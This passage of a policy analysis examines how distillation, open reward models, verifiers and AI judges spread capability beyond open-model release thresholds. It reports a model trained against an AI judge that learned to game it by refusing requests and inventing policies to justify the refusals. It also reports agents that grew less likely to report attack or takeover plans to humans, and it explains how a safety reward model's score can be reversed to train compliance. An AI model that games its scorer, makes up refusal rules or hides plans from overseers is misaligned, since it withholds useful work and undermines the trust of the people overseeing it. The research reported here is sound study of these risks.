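A better experiment would start with several base models trained with, for example, 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. Independent teams would train each one into an agent without using a stronger model's outputs, and would record everything they spent, including on failed runs and task preparation. They would test the agents on new problems in software, web research and office work, to see whether the gains carry over to work the training didn't cover. Researchers would then compare the cost of reaching the target from each model with the cost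 of reaching it from a builder's best alternative if that tier were closed.

If the 10^22 models stalled far below the target however much reinforcement learning they received, a low open tier would spread little general agentic capability through fine-tuning. If they reached the target for a few thousand dollars, the advocates would be right about even a very low tier. Stalling seems more likely, because a weaker model fails every attempt at more of its training tasks and so has less to learn from, but builders might get around that by starting with easier tasks and working up.

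## Distillation from stronger models into open ones

A small open model usually learns more from a stronger model than from practising alone. When Liang and colleagues added a teacher to their self-play training, the further gain was about twice the gain from self-play alone. In mathematics the effect can be much larger. By a rough calculation, about $1,100 of computing is enough to bring a 32-billion-parameter open model to 91% of its teacher's score on a hard competition.

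### Copying a teacher's answers

The developer first collects prompts of the kind the student should handle, such as mathematics problems or software bugs. The teacher answers them, and the developer saves the answers, with the reasoning if it is visible. The developer then filters out failures by checking mathematical answers against known solutions, running the code, or having another model grade the rest. The student trains on the remaining pairs of prompts and answers. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the teacher wrote the examples. Many developers add reinforcement learning afterwards.

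AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026), which reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small case of distillation. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's closed o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples. They used these to train Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and could reuse them without querying o1 again.

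In the strict, original sense of the word, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, and not only from the token the teacher chose. If the teacher gives token x a probability p(x) and the student gives it q(x), training reduces

−Σ p(x) log q(x)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose that after "She put the cup on the", the teacher gives "table" 70%, "shelf" 20% and "floor" 10%. A student with access to the probabilities sees all three numbers at once. A student with only the text sees one word, perhaps "table", and training reduces −log q("table"). Over many samples the two quantities have the same average, so a student with enough text is aiming at the same target. A laboratory that hides the probabilities makes copying less efficient but doesn't prevent it.

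### Student for a closed teacher, or teacher for anyone

Suppose a rule lets a company publish the weights of a model with 7 billion parameters but not those of a much stronger one, which stays on the company's servers. Customers can still buy the stronger model's answers. Anyone who has downloaded the small model can train it on those answers, and it may then exceed the abilities that the regulator tested, without anyone publishing the stronger model's weights. The most that people can do with open models therefore depends partly on how good closed models' answers are, and it can rise when those answers improve, even if no new open model comes out.

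An open model can also be the teacher, which lets the builder run it privately and see all its reasoning and output probabilities, with no account for anyone to ban. DeepSeek's R1 has been available for this purpose since January 2025. Small open models can be useful teachers too. American security agencies list gpt-oss-20b, a 20-billion-parameter open model from OpenAI, among the models that the Chinese company Moonshot distilled.

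### What R1's students could do

DeepSeek produced about 800,000 examples with R1 and used them to train several Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the trained models' scores on AIME and MATH, which are sets of competition mathematics problems, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (%) | MATH (%) | GPQA (%) |
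|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5 student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5 student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5 student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5 student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest student kept 86% of its teacher's score on MATH but only 36% on the harder AIME. On GPQA, where each question has four options, it scored little better than the 25% expected from guessing. Small models seem to learn a method of solving problems much more easily than the knowledge that science questions require.

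Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. It guesses, with low confidence, that the reduction is several-fold across a broad range of tasks.

These results date from early 2025, and distilled models such as Muse Glimmer have since become competent agents. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports an experiment by Anthropic in which a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 reached 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified. A student model trained only on summaries of the reasoning reached 71.8%.

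The difference between those two students is more informative than either score, because some open models already do well on SWE-bench Verified before outsiders train them further, and a high final score doesn't show how much the teacher added. The student trained on full reasoning scored 8.6 points higher than the one trained on summaries, which is more than any of the reinforcement-learning gains in the previous section's experiments. This suggests that much of what students learn comes from the steps before the answer.

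### The cost of copying

The R1 examples averaged around 5,000 tokens each, so 800,000 of them come to about 4 billion tokens. Training the 32-billion-parameter student on all of them once takes

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 8 × 10^20 FLOP

This is about a thirteenth of 10^22 FLOP, the level above which the MIRI draft treaty would require permission. Sixteen H100s working at 40% of peak speed would finish in about 34 hours, at a cost of about $1,100 if each GPU-hour costs $2. Several passes over the data would multiply the compute, but even twelve would stay under the limit.

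Producing the examples also takes compute. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, so R1 would need about 3 × 10^20 FLOP to write 4 billion tokens, and more if the developer discarded many answers. A developer who runs an open teacher could generate the examples on the same chips used for training. With a closed teacher, the developer pays by the token, and at an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens the examples would cost $40,000, far more than training on them.

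Regulators would struggle to detect this kind of distillation. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the European Union, the United States and Britain all rely on compute figures reported by developers, and that none has an independent technical way to check whether a developer has used distillation to avoid a threshold. Aguirre's rule for counting a teacher model's compute would also depend on such figures.

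Distillation takes little compute because the student has already been pretrained. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts the training data for Qwen2.5-72B at 18 trillion tokens. If Alibaba used as much data for the smaller versions, pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than 4,000 times as much as the distillation. The table below applies the same assumption to all four students.

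| Student | Estimated pretraining compute | Below 10^24 FLOP? | Below 10^23 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters | 3.5 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 14 billion | 1.5 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 7 billion | 7.6 × 10^23 | Yes | No |
| 1.5 billion | 1.6 × 10^23 | Yes | No |

The two best students would therefore have exceeded a 10^24 FLOP limit on the open tier, and all four would have exceeded a 10^23 limit. So the R1 results are good evidence that distillation strengthens existing open models, but much weaker evidence about models in a strict open tier, which would start with less knowledge. Under a treaty that left existing models in circulation, as the MIRI draft would, people could still use all four.

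### What students fail to learn

Small students lose some of their teacher's knowledge, which limits how much capability distillation can spread. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities. OpenAI apparently distilled its "mini" models from larger ones, and the mini models often do worse on questions that require recalling facts. However, people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

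Test scores can also overstate how closely a student matches its teacher, because developers tend to collect training examples that resemble popular tests. Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis found that the open model Kimi K3 scored higher than the closed Claude Fable 5 on agent tests they selected. They still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better software around it. They also think public tests are an imperfect guide to real work.

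Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports from the company's own research that distilling a frontier model can help a student model reach dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking, even when the copied exchanges contain little about either. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it wants governments to act against distillation, but the conclusion is plausible. Better general reasoning would let a student make more use of any biology it learned in pretraining. If so, a regulator could not make distillation safe just by keeping dangerous subjects out of the teacher's answers. The effect should be weaker for small students, which know less before distillation.

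Distillation doesn't replace reinforcement learning either. A student that copies successful attempts learns what a good agent does when all goes well but gets little practice recovering from its own mistakes. Epoch AI, following Nathan Lambert, expects laboratories that distill to keep building their own training tasks and running reinforcement learning at scale. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026), Lambert argues that distillation is losing importance because post-training now depends more on a model's own experience than on finding the smartest teacher.

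That matters for the third premise of the case against open tiers, which is much stronger if the saving from building on an open model grows. A several-fold saving is substantial, but if Lambert is right, it may be shrinking.

### The dispute over Chinese laboratories

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. OpenAI had made similar accusations, and in April the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns.

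Anthropic's September report described further campaigns by seven laboratories. For five of them it gave counts.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

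The other two, SenseTime and MiniMax, got their data through intermediaries, which makes it harder to count. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to American models, probably to collect the exchanges.

The counts measure how much the laboratories used Claude, not how much their models improved. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers its answers, so part of their traffic also served customers. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

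Also in September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), published a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies contend that these companies extracted billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is "the core" of their development strategy. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

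Some of the dates are hard to reconcile. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after that period and seven months after DeepSeek published R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Anthropic names Qwen 3.5 as one of the models that Alibaba improved with Claude's reasoning, but Lambert was already discussing Qwen 3.5 in February, before the exchanges that Anthropic counted. The agencies do say that Alibaba distilled American models in late 2025, which would have been early enough for Qwen 3.5.

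If they are right, the small Qwen3.5 models that outsiders now train into agents may owe some of their ability to closed American models. GLM-5.3 may owe some of its hacking ability to such models too. Anthropic reports that before GLM-5.3's release, Z.ai researchers built security puzzles from public records of software flaws and collected solutions from another American laboratory's best model.

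Chinese officials reject the accusations. The foreign ministry called them unfounded and attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. In earlier private talks, in July, officials also defended the technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, though they made no concrete commitments.

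The commerce ministry is right about distillation as a technique, which Anthropic itself calls legitimate and widely used. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers also basing products on Chinese open models. But those developers used weights that their owners had published for anyone to use, so the comparison doesn't address Anthropic's complaint about false identities, stolen payment cards and access that its terms forbid.

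Whether the copying was lawful makes little difference for a release rule, because a student model learns as much from answers obtained by fraud as from answers bought honestly.

### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In February, Lambert thought that constant distillation probably explained a large part of open models' ability to keep up, but that its role was declining.

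Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three periods and measure how long an open model took to match the first closed model of each. In the reasoning period, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview, it took 8.5 months. In the agent period, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. The researchers attribute this catching up to laboratories working out what the leader had done and reproducing it, with distillation speeding up the process, but they do not separate the causes.

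GLM-5.3 came close to Claude Mythos Preview at finding working exploits. Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview to the public and saw no attempts to distil it. So Z.ai seems to have brought GLM-5.3 to that level without using the best model as a teacher, by distilling weaker closed models, through its own training, or both.

The cleanest test would be to train two copies of the same open model with equal compute and equally good tasks, one with a closed teacher's outputs and one without. Nobody has published such an experiment at the scale of a leading Chinese model. Until someone does, the evidence doesn't justify calling distillation "the main reason", and "one factor" is true but too vague to be informative. The evidence does support the narrower claim that distillation gives open models abilities more cheaply than their developers could have produced them alone.

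### Withholding the teacher

Defenders of an open tier can reply that the laboratory running a closed model controls which answers it gives. If training on those answers makes a harmless open model dangerous, the laboratory could limit them, and the release rule could stay the same.

Laboratories have started to make distillation harder, mainly by hiding their models' reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence of a reduction of around 90 to 99% in harvested data. According to O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026), OpenAI cut the success rate of attempts to extract protected reasoning in one internal test from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic and OpenAI both found that student models learned more from exact reasoning than from summaries.

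However, even a 99% reduction may leave enough to be useful. One per cent of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges is about 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train R1's students, though for Z.ai it would be only 34,000. Anthropic's own student still scored 71.8% after learning from summaries. A laboratory can hardly stop showing these, because customers need them to follow what an agent is doing. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that some defences that seem effective straight after distillation fail once the student gets further reinforcement learning.

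Withholding also has to work at every laboratory. When Anthropic's safeguards frustrated Z.ai's attempts to copy Fable's hacking skills, Z.ai's staff turned to Opus 4.6 and the other American company's model because they judged their safeguards weaker. Anthropic admits that the commercial incentives favor allowing distillation, since distillers are paying customers. According to 许, it has given up meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens of traffic by turning them away.

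Measures against distillation can also make models less useful to honest customers. O'Shei objects that people pay for reasoning tokens and need to read them to notice when an agent is going wrong. The three American agencies advise companies to alter their responses subtly when they suspect distillation, so a customer wrongly suspected could receive worse answers without knowing it.

The surest defence against distillation is not to sell access at all. Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview suggests that this stops direct copying, although it didn't stop GLM-5.3 from coming close. But a company that sold no access to its best models would lose most of their commercial value, and the public couldn't use them. Withholding access also doesn't help with transcripts that somebody has already saved and resold, which are as hard to recall as released weights.

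It is therefore tempting to say that distillation is a leak from the closed tier and not from the open one. In fact it needs both. Suppose that a certain agent costs the following amounts to build:

| | No open model to start from | Open model available |
|---|---|---|
| No access to a closed teacher | $100 million | $20 million |
| Access to a closed teacher | $60 million | $2 million |

Publishing the open model cuts a builder's costs by 80% without a teacher model and by 97% with one. Selling the teacher's answers cuts them by 40% without the open model and by 90% with it. Each release increases the savings from the other, so there is no correct way to divide the blame between them. A government would do better to compare the cost of closing each route. If laboratories can limit their outputs reliably and at low cost, that is a reason to leave small models open. If one careless laboratory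 is enough to supply everyone with a teacher's answers, restricting open models looks better, at least for those not yet released.

The defences introduced in autumn 2026 may help show how much distillation matters. If Chinese laboratories have lost 90% or more of this data and the gap between open and closed models widens in 2027, the American official's view will look more convincing. If the gap stays at a few months, the laboratories probably had other ways to keep up. New American chip restrictions could also widen the gap, which will complicate the comparison.

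A low size limit on open models would make closed laboratories' defences more important. Developers whom those laboratories shut out can currently distil from Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, which are only months behind the closed models and will answer any request once their safeguards are removed. If an international rule stopped new open releases of that size, these models would remain available as teachers but would not improve. Small open models could then learn from newer teachers only through what the closed laboratories sold or failed to protect.

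## Open reward models, verifiers and AI judges

A developer can train an agent by reinforcement learning without a teacher's answers, but needs a way to score the agent's attempts, because the scores determine which behaviour the training strengthens. Many open scorers would easily meet a rule's test for narrowness. Some produce only a single number, and others are short programs with no trained weights. Advocates of restriction worry that such tools help outsiders turn general models into agents. Experiments so far suggest that having a decent scorer matters a great deal, but that developers who lost access to any particular open scorer could usually replace it cheaply.

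### One training step

Suppose a model makes eight attempts to fix a software bug, and a program runs the project's tests on each. Two attempts pass and score 1, and six fail and score 0, so the average is 0.25. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, compares each attempt with that average:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

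The standard deviation here is 0.43, so each successful attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make every token in the successful attempts more probable and every token in the failures less probable, in proportion to these advantages. An older method trained a second model to predict the score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of computing.

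A full run repeats the scoring many times. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) used 120 tasks per step with eight attempts at each, so 100 steps required 96,000 scores.

Suppose the program wrongly passes one of the six bad fixes. The average score rises to 0.375, and all three passing fixes get +1.29, so the model learns the bad fix as strongly as the good ones. If the program instead rejects both good fixes, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. In both cases, the scorer only selects among fixes the model has already tried and doesn't show it how to write new ones, so it can't replace a capable base model.

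### Three kinds of scorer

A learned reward model is usually a general language model that a developer has modified to output one number instead of text. The developer trains it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which people or another model preferred. If it gives the answers scores r₁ and r₂, the probability it assigns to the first being the better one is

1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

A lead of one point corresponds to 73%, and training adjusts the scores to match the recorded preferences.

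*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes eight open reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 26 million selected pairs. The 1.7-billion-parameter version beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter one on average. Most questions in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) require a scorer to pick the right answer out of four, so guessing would get about 25%. The best Skywork model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 84.1%, ahead of two closed models used as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.5%) and Claude Opus 4 (76.5%). On mathematics, however, it scored 77.6% against Gemini's 89.8%. *Skill-RM* (2026), which averages three such tests, lists it at 85.6%, compared with 74.0% for a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

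Under the European Commission's usual test for a general-purpose model, which is whether it can generate language, this kind of scorer would probably count as narrow. But the open reward models listed in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) were all built from general models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2, and they keep most of the original weights. How much general capability such a release spreads therefore depends mainly on whether its base model was already public, as with other narrow products.

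A verifier checks whether an answer is correct. For code, this usually means running tests. For formal mathematics, it means running a proof checker such as Lean, which is free software. Math-Verify, an open program, compares a model's final answer with a known solution. Such programs are fast and cost almost nothing to run, but they can reject a correct answer because of how it is written. In one example from *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a rule-based checker rejects "4pi" because the reference answer is "4π". Developers have therefore also trained language models to check answers, such as CompassVerifier, whose largest version has 32 billion parameters.

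An AI judge is an ordinary language model instructed to grade answers. The developer often supplies a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, and the judge decides whether the answer meets each one. This lets developers use reinforcement learning for tasks such as medical advice or legal analysis, where no program can check the whole answer. Popular open judges include OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 models with 26 and 31 billion parameters. These are all general models, so a release rule would apply to them as it would to any other general model of their size.

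Wang and colleagues compared all these kinds except learned reward models on 2,530 worked solutions to university science and engineering problems. Scorers had to reject "lucky guesses", in which faulty reasoning led to the right answer. Math-Verify agreed with human experts on 65.9% of the solutions, CompassVerifier on 73.3% and gpt-oss-120b on 81.6%. DeepSeek-V3.2, a larger open model, reached 87.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best closed model tested, reached 88.6%.

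Open judges are also cheap. Grading 96,000 answers to medical questions would cost about $43 with Gemma 4 26B and $12,800 with Claude Opus 4.6 at the prices Plesner and colleagues recorded, though they had Opus grade each criterion separately. Running Gemma privately for the same job would take about 14 hours on one H100.

### Tasks that come with their own scoring

A builder training an agent also needs tasks and somewhere safe for the agent to attempt them. A training environment combines a task, a workspace with the software it needs and a way of scoring the result. Open collections such as SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym supply bugs from real software projects and the tests that a correct fix must pass.

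*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a small group can do with such material. The group trained an open Nvidia base model with 120 billion parameters on 147 environments containing 2.2 million tasks, drawn partly from open collections. Up to nine copies of the model worked together, with one acting as chief executive and hiring the others as specialists. Over 200 steps of reinforcement learning, the average score on 16 tests not used in training rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The trained model also beat Nemotron 3 Super, which Nvidia made from the same base, on every test when each model used its better configuration.

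This is probably the best evidence that open training tools help people build agents, but it doesn't separate the effect of the environments from that of the group's other changes, including the training method and the software that let the copies cooperate. Public collections also need work before they are useful. Zhang, Xu and colleagues, for instance, used closed models to find the faulty tests in theirs.

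### The same student with different scorers

Two groups have isolated the scorer's contribution by training the same model several times and changing only the scorer. Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models on problems with known answers and averaged the results of seven tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere, to follow precise instructions about things like length and format. They tested it on IFEval, which automatically checks whether a model has followed such instructions.

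| Scorer used in training | Qwen3-8B-Base, seven tests (%) | Qwen3-14B-Base, seven tests (%) | Command R7B, IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 17.1 | 24.8 | 73.9 |
| Rule-based program | 35.0 | 39.1 | 87.2 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 34.2 | 40.7 | – |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 37.2 | 42.1 | – |
| Command R7B as its own judge | – | – | 73.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b as judge | 41.3 | 44.8 | 82.4 |
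| gpt-oss-120b as judge | 41.7 | 47.1 | 84.0 |

Changing the scorer from Math-Verify, a free program, to gpt-oss-120b added a substantial seven or eight points for the Qwen models. But Math-Verify had already accounted for 73% of the total improvement for the smaller model and 64% for the larger one.

Part of the judge's advantage also came from Wang and colleagues asking it to check the reasoning as well as the final answer. When gpt-oss-120b checked only the final answer, as Math-Verify does, the smaller model reached 37.1% and the larger one 43.2%. Most of the smaller model's extra gain therefore came from checking the reasoning, which a builder could have any competent judge do.

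On IFEval, the program did better than either judge. The comparison favours the program, because training used the same kinds of checks as the final test. It still shows that a judge is unnecessary where someone can specify exactly what counts as success.

In Dash and colleagues' experiments, the grading checklist mattered about as much as the judge. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the student reached 82.4% using checklists written by DeepSeek's R1, but only 75.1% using checklists it wrote itself. Restricting judges while leaving good checklists in circulation would therefore leave much of the benefit available.

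Specialised verifiers look easier to do without. *CompassVerifier* (2025) reports better training results with its own model than with Math-Verify. But in Wang and colleagues' experiments, results with the two were within two points of each other, and each gave the better result for one of the student models.

Learned reward models are replaceable for a different reason. Malik and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter model with each of 17 reward models. The model averaged 54.1% on nine tests before this training and around 60% after training with any reasonably good reward model, even though those reward models' RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8% to 68.5%. Training directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model, reached 60.3%. Reward models built from a different line of models than the model being trained often helped much less, even some with the highest RewardBench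 2 scores. Malik and colleagues advise builders to copy the recipe of a good reward model instead of downloading it.

Theory gives a reason to expect such mismatches. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that learning can be slow if a reward model gives a student's answers nearly equal scores, even when it ranks them correctly. A reward model may separate one student's answers well and another's poorly, so no single release will suit every builder.

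### When a scorer misleads

Training reinforces whatever gets high scores, including answers that exploit mistakes in the scoring. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained Llama-3.1-8B against a small judge that reasoned before grading. The Llama model learned to refuse the user's request, invent a policy that the request supposedly broke, and add a note that the refusal was appropriate. Much stronger judges also gave these answers high scores. On a popular creative writing test judged by GPT-4.1, the model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

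A builder who followed only the scores would have used a lot of computing to train a model that wrote useless answers. Liu and colleagues' longest runs took around 120 hours on 64 GPUs, with half of the GPUs running the judge. But a builder who read a few dozen answers would notice the problem, and could go back to an earlier version or change the judge. Exploitation of the judge therefore makes training slower and more laborious but does not prevent it.

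Programs can be exploited too. Zarov and colleagues audited their environments and found leaked reference answers, solutions that agents could recover from the workspace, and tasks that agents could pass with a lookup table. They had to harden the environments against these shortcuts, which takes skilled work that the download doesn't include.

Very weak judges can make a student worse. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with 12 different judges. On hard questions, its score rose from 16% to 34% with either Gemma 4 model, but fell to 8% when Qwen3-8B graded itself. With LFM2 24B, the weakest judge, the smallest student ended up giving answers about one token long. Dash and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they trained one model as both student and judge. The model learned to approve almost everything, and its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1%. With several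 safeguards, the score instead rose, but only to 77.0%.

A judge doesn't always have to be stronger than its student, though. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training with Qwen3-4B as the judge raised the 14-billion-parameter model from 24.8% to 42.2%, probably because the judge could compare answers with a reference. Without reference answers, the judge's ability would probably limit the student more. All the students in these comparisons had at most 14 billion parameters, so the results don't show that open judges could train a model beyond the frontier.

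Dash and colleagues point out that exact checks are possible for only a narrow part of useful work. This was a stronger reason to doubt that capability leaks this way before cheap AI judges could grade medical, legal and financial answers. Training can also improve some skills outside the scored tasks. Dash and colleagues trained their student model only on instruction-following, but its score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 87.6% to 90.2%.

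For some tasks, good examples improve a model far more than a good scorer does. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built 1,877 problems about diagnosing failed AI training runs, with a program to grade the answers. In a pilot, 15 steps of reinforcement learning with GRPO raised the base model's score on the hard problems only from 0.311 to 0.314, while fine-tuning on 1,200 worked examples raised it to 0.785. Fifteen steps is a very short run, but in the full study reinforcement learning still added only a modest amount after fine-tuning on the examples. GRPO learns by comparing attempts at the same problem, and the remaining errors were mostly the same in every attempt. For a builder working on a task like this, a public set of worked examples would spread more capability than a public verifier.

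### Tools that safety researchers also need

Restricting scorers would also deprive safety researchers of them. RewardBench 2 includes 450 prompts that test whether a scorer correctly identifies when a model should refuse a harmful request. Developers use such scorers to train models to refuse, and researchers use AI judges to grade thousands of answers in safety tests.

Zarov and colleagues found that throughout training, their agents refused to join a cyberattack or seize control from people, but became less likely to report such plans to humans. They suspect this happened because nothing in training rewarded reporting, and they intend to try rewarding it. Outside researchers who wanted to test that explanation would need similar environments and scorers.

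An exemption for safety tools would be hard to limit to safety uses, because anyone can reverse the scores these tools give. If a reward model gives refusals of dangerous requests a high score, a builder can train on the negative of that score and get a model that complies. Both uses need exactly the same file, so a regulator can't sort scorers by their intended purpose. Reversing the score probably adds little danger for open models whose safeguards people can already remove by other means.

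Compute limits wouldn't cover most scorers either. If each answer in Skywork's 26 million pairs averaged 500 tokens, counting the prompt, training the 8-billion-parameter version on all of them once would take about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP. That is roughly an eighth of the threshold at which MIRI's draft treaty would require permission.

The possible targets differ in how much harm a restriction would do:

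- Restricting test programs and proof checkers would interfere with ordinary software development and mathematics, and builders could rewrite many of them in an afternoon.
- Restricting learned reward models would be easier, but builders could train directly on preference pairs or use a judge.
- Restricting judges would mean restricting general language models, which is the original dispute about the open tier.
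- Restricting large collections of training environments looks the most practical, since they take real work to assemble and harden.

Even the last of these has a drawback. Researchers need benchmarks to find out what open models can do, but a collection of software bugs with tests can serve as training material as well as a benchmark. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that publishing their methods makes it easier to build more capable groups of agents. They judge that letting more researchers outside the big laboratories study such groups is better for safety overall, but reserve the right to change their minds.

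### Measuring what a restriction would cost a builder

A scorer's test accuracy is not enough to measure the leak. Yu et al. (2026), in *No Free Checker*, a survey of verifiers for robots, recommend judging a verifier by the model it trains, because accuracy and training results can diverge. Plesner and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b agreed with the reference graders more than the closed model Grok 4.20 did on the full set of medical questions, yet the student it trained scored 37%, compared with 46% for Grok's. Wang and colleagues did find a close match between accuracy and training results, but they tested only five verifiers, on problems with known answers.

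Existing results allow a rough estimate, for one case, of what builders would lose if open judges disappeared. Qwen3-8B reached 32% on the hard medical questions with Gemini 3 Flash, a closed judge, and 34% with the open Gemma judges. Gemini 3 Flash cost about five times as much as Gemma 4 26B in Plesner and colleagues' screening tests, so grading 96,000 answers would cost perhaps $220 instead of $43. A builder with paid access to closed judges would spend less than $200 more and lose perhaps two percentage points. A builder shut out by the closed laboratories would lose much more, because no simple program can grade medical advice.

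These sums leave out labour, which is probably the main cost of making environments. To measure it, researchers could give several teams the same open base model, computing budget and set of target skills. They could let some teams use every public scorer and environment, and limit the rest to ordinary software and whatever they built themselves. Half of the limited teams could also pay for closed judges. Researchers would record the hours and money each team spent before its agent reached a fixed score on new tasks, and would read samples of the agents' work to catch any that earned their scores by exploiting the scorer.

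If the restricted teams reached the target only a few weeks late, withholding the tools would barely slow a determined group. If they took a year longer or never reached it, the advocates would have a strong case for restricting environments in particular. The delay would probably be short for software and mathematics, where checks are easy to write, and longer for web research and office work.

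## Falling compute requirements and fixed release thresholds

A release threshold fixed in FLOP becomes less effective over time because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Published estimates of how quickly the required compute falls range from about 1.6× to 60× per year. MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone use up to 10^22 FLOP without permission. If a capability first took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the compute it requires would fall below that limit in just over twelve years at the slowest estimated rate and in less than a year and a half at the fastest. The faster estimates fit recent models better, but they probably overstate how quickly small training runs improve.

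Researchers call the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability "catch-up algorithmic progress". If the requirement falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today will take 3 × 10^24 next year and 10^24 the year after. The name is slightly misleading because it also covers improvements in training data. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier, because later developers can train on the leader's outputs and already know that the capability is achievable.

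### Estimates from past models

The familiar figure of 3× a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who fitted a statistical model to data on 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. In this statistical model, errors in predicting text fall with more parameters, more data and the passage of time. They estimated that the passage of time over the whole period reduced errors as much as multiplying compute by about 22,000 would have. The study covers only pretraining, and its data end before most of the recent advances in reasoning and agents.

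Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wanted to measure progress in what models can do, but few benchmarks last long enough to compare old models with new ones. They therefore placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using

score = σ(α(C − D))

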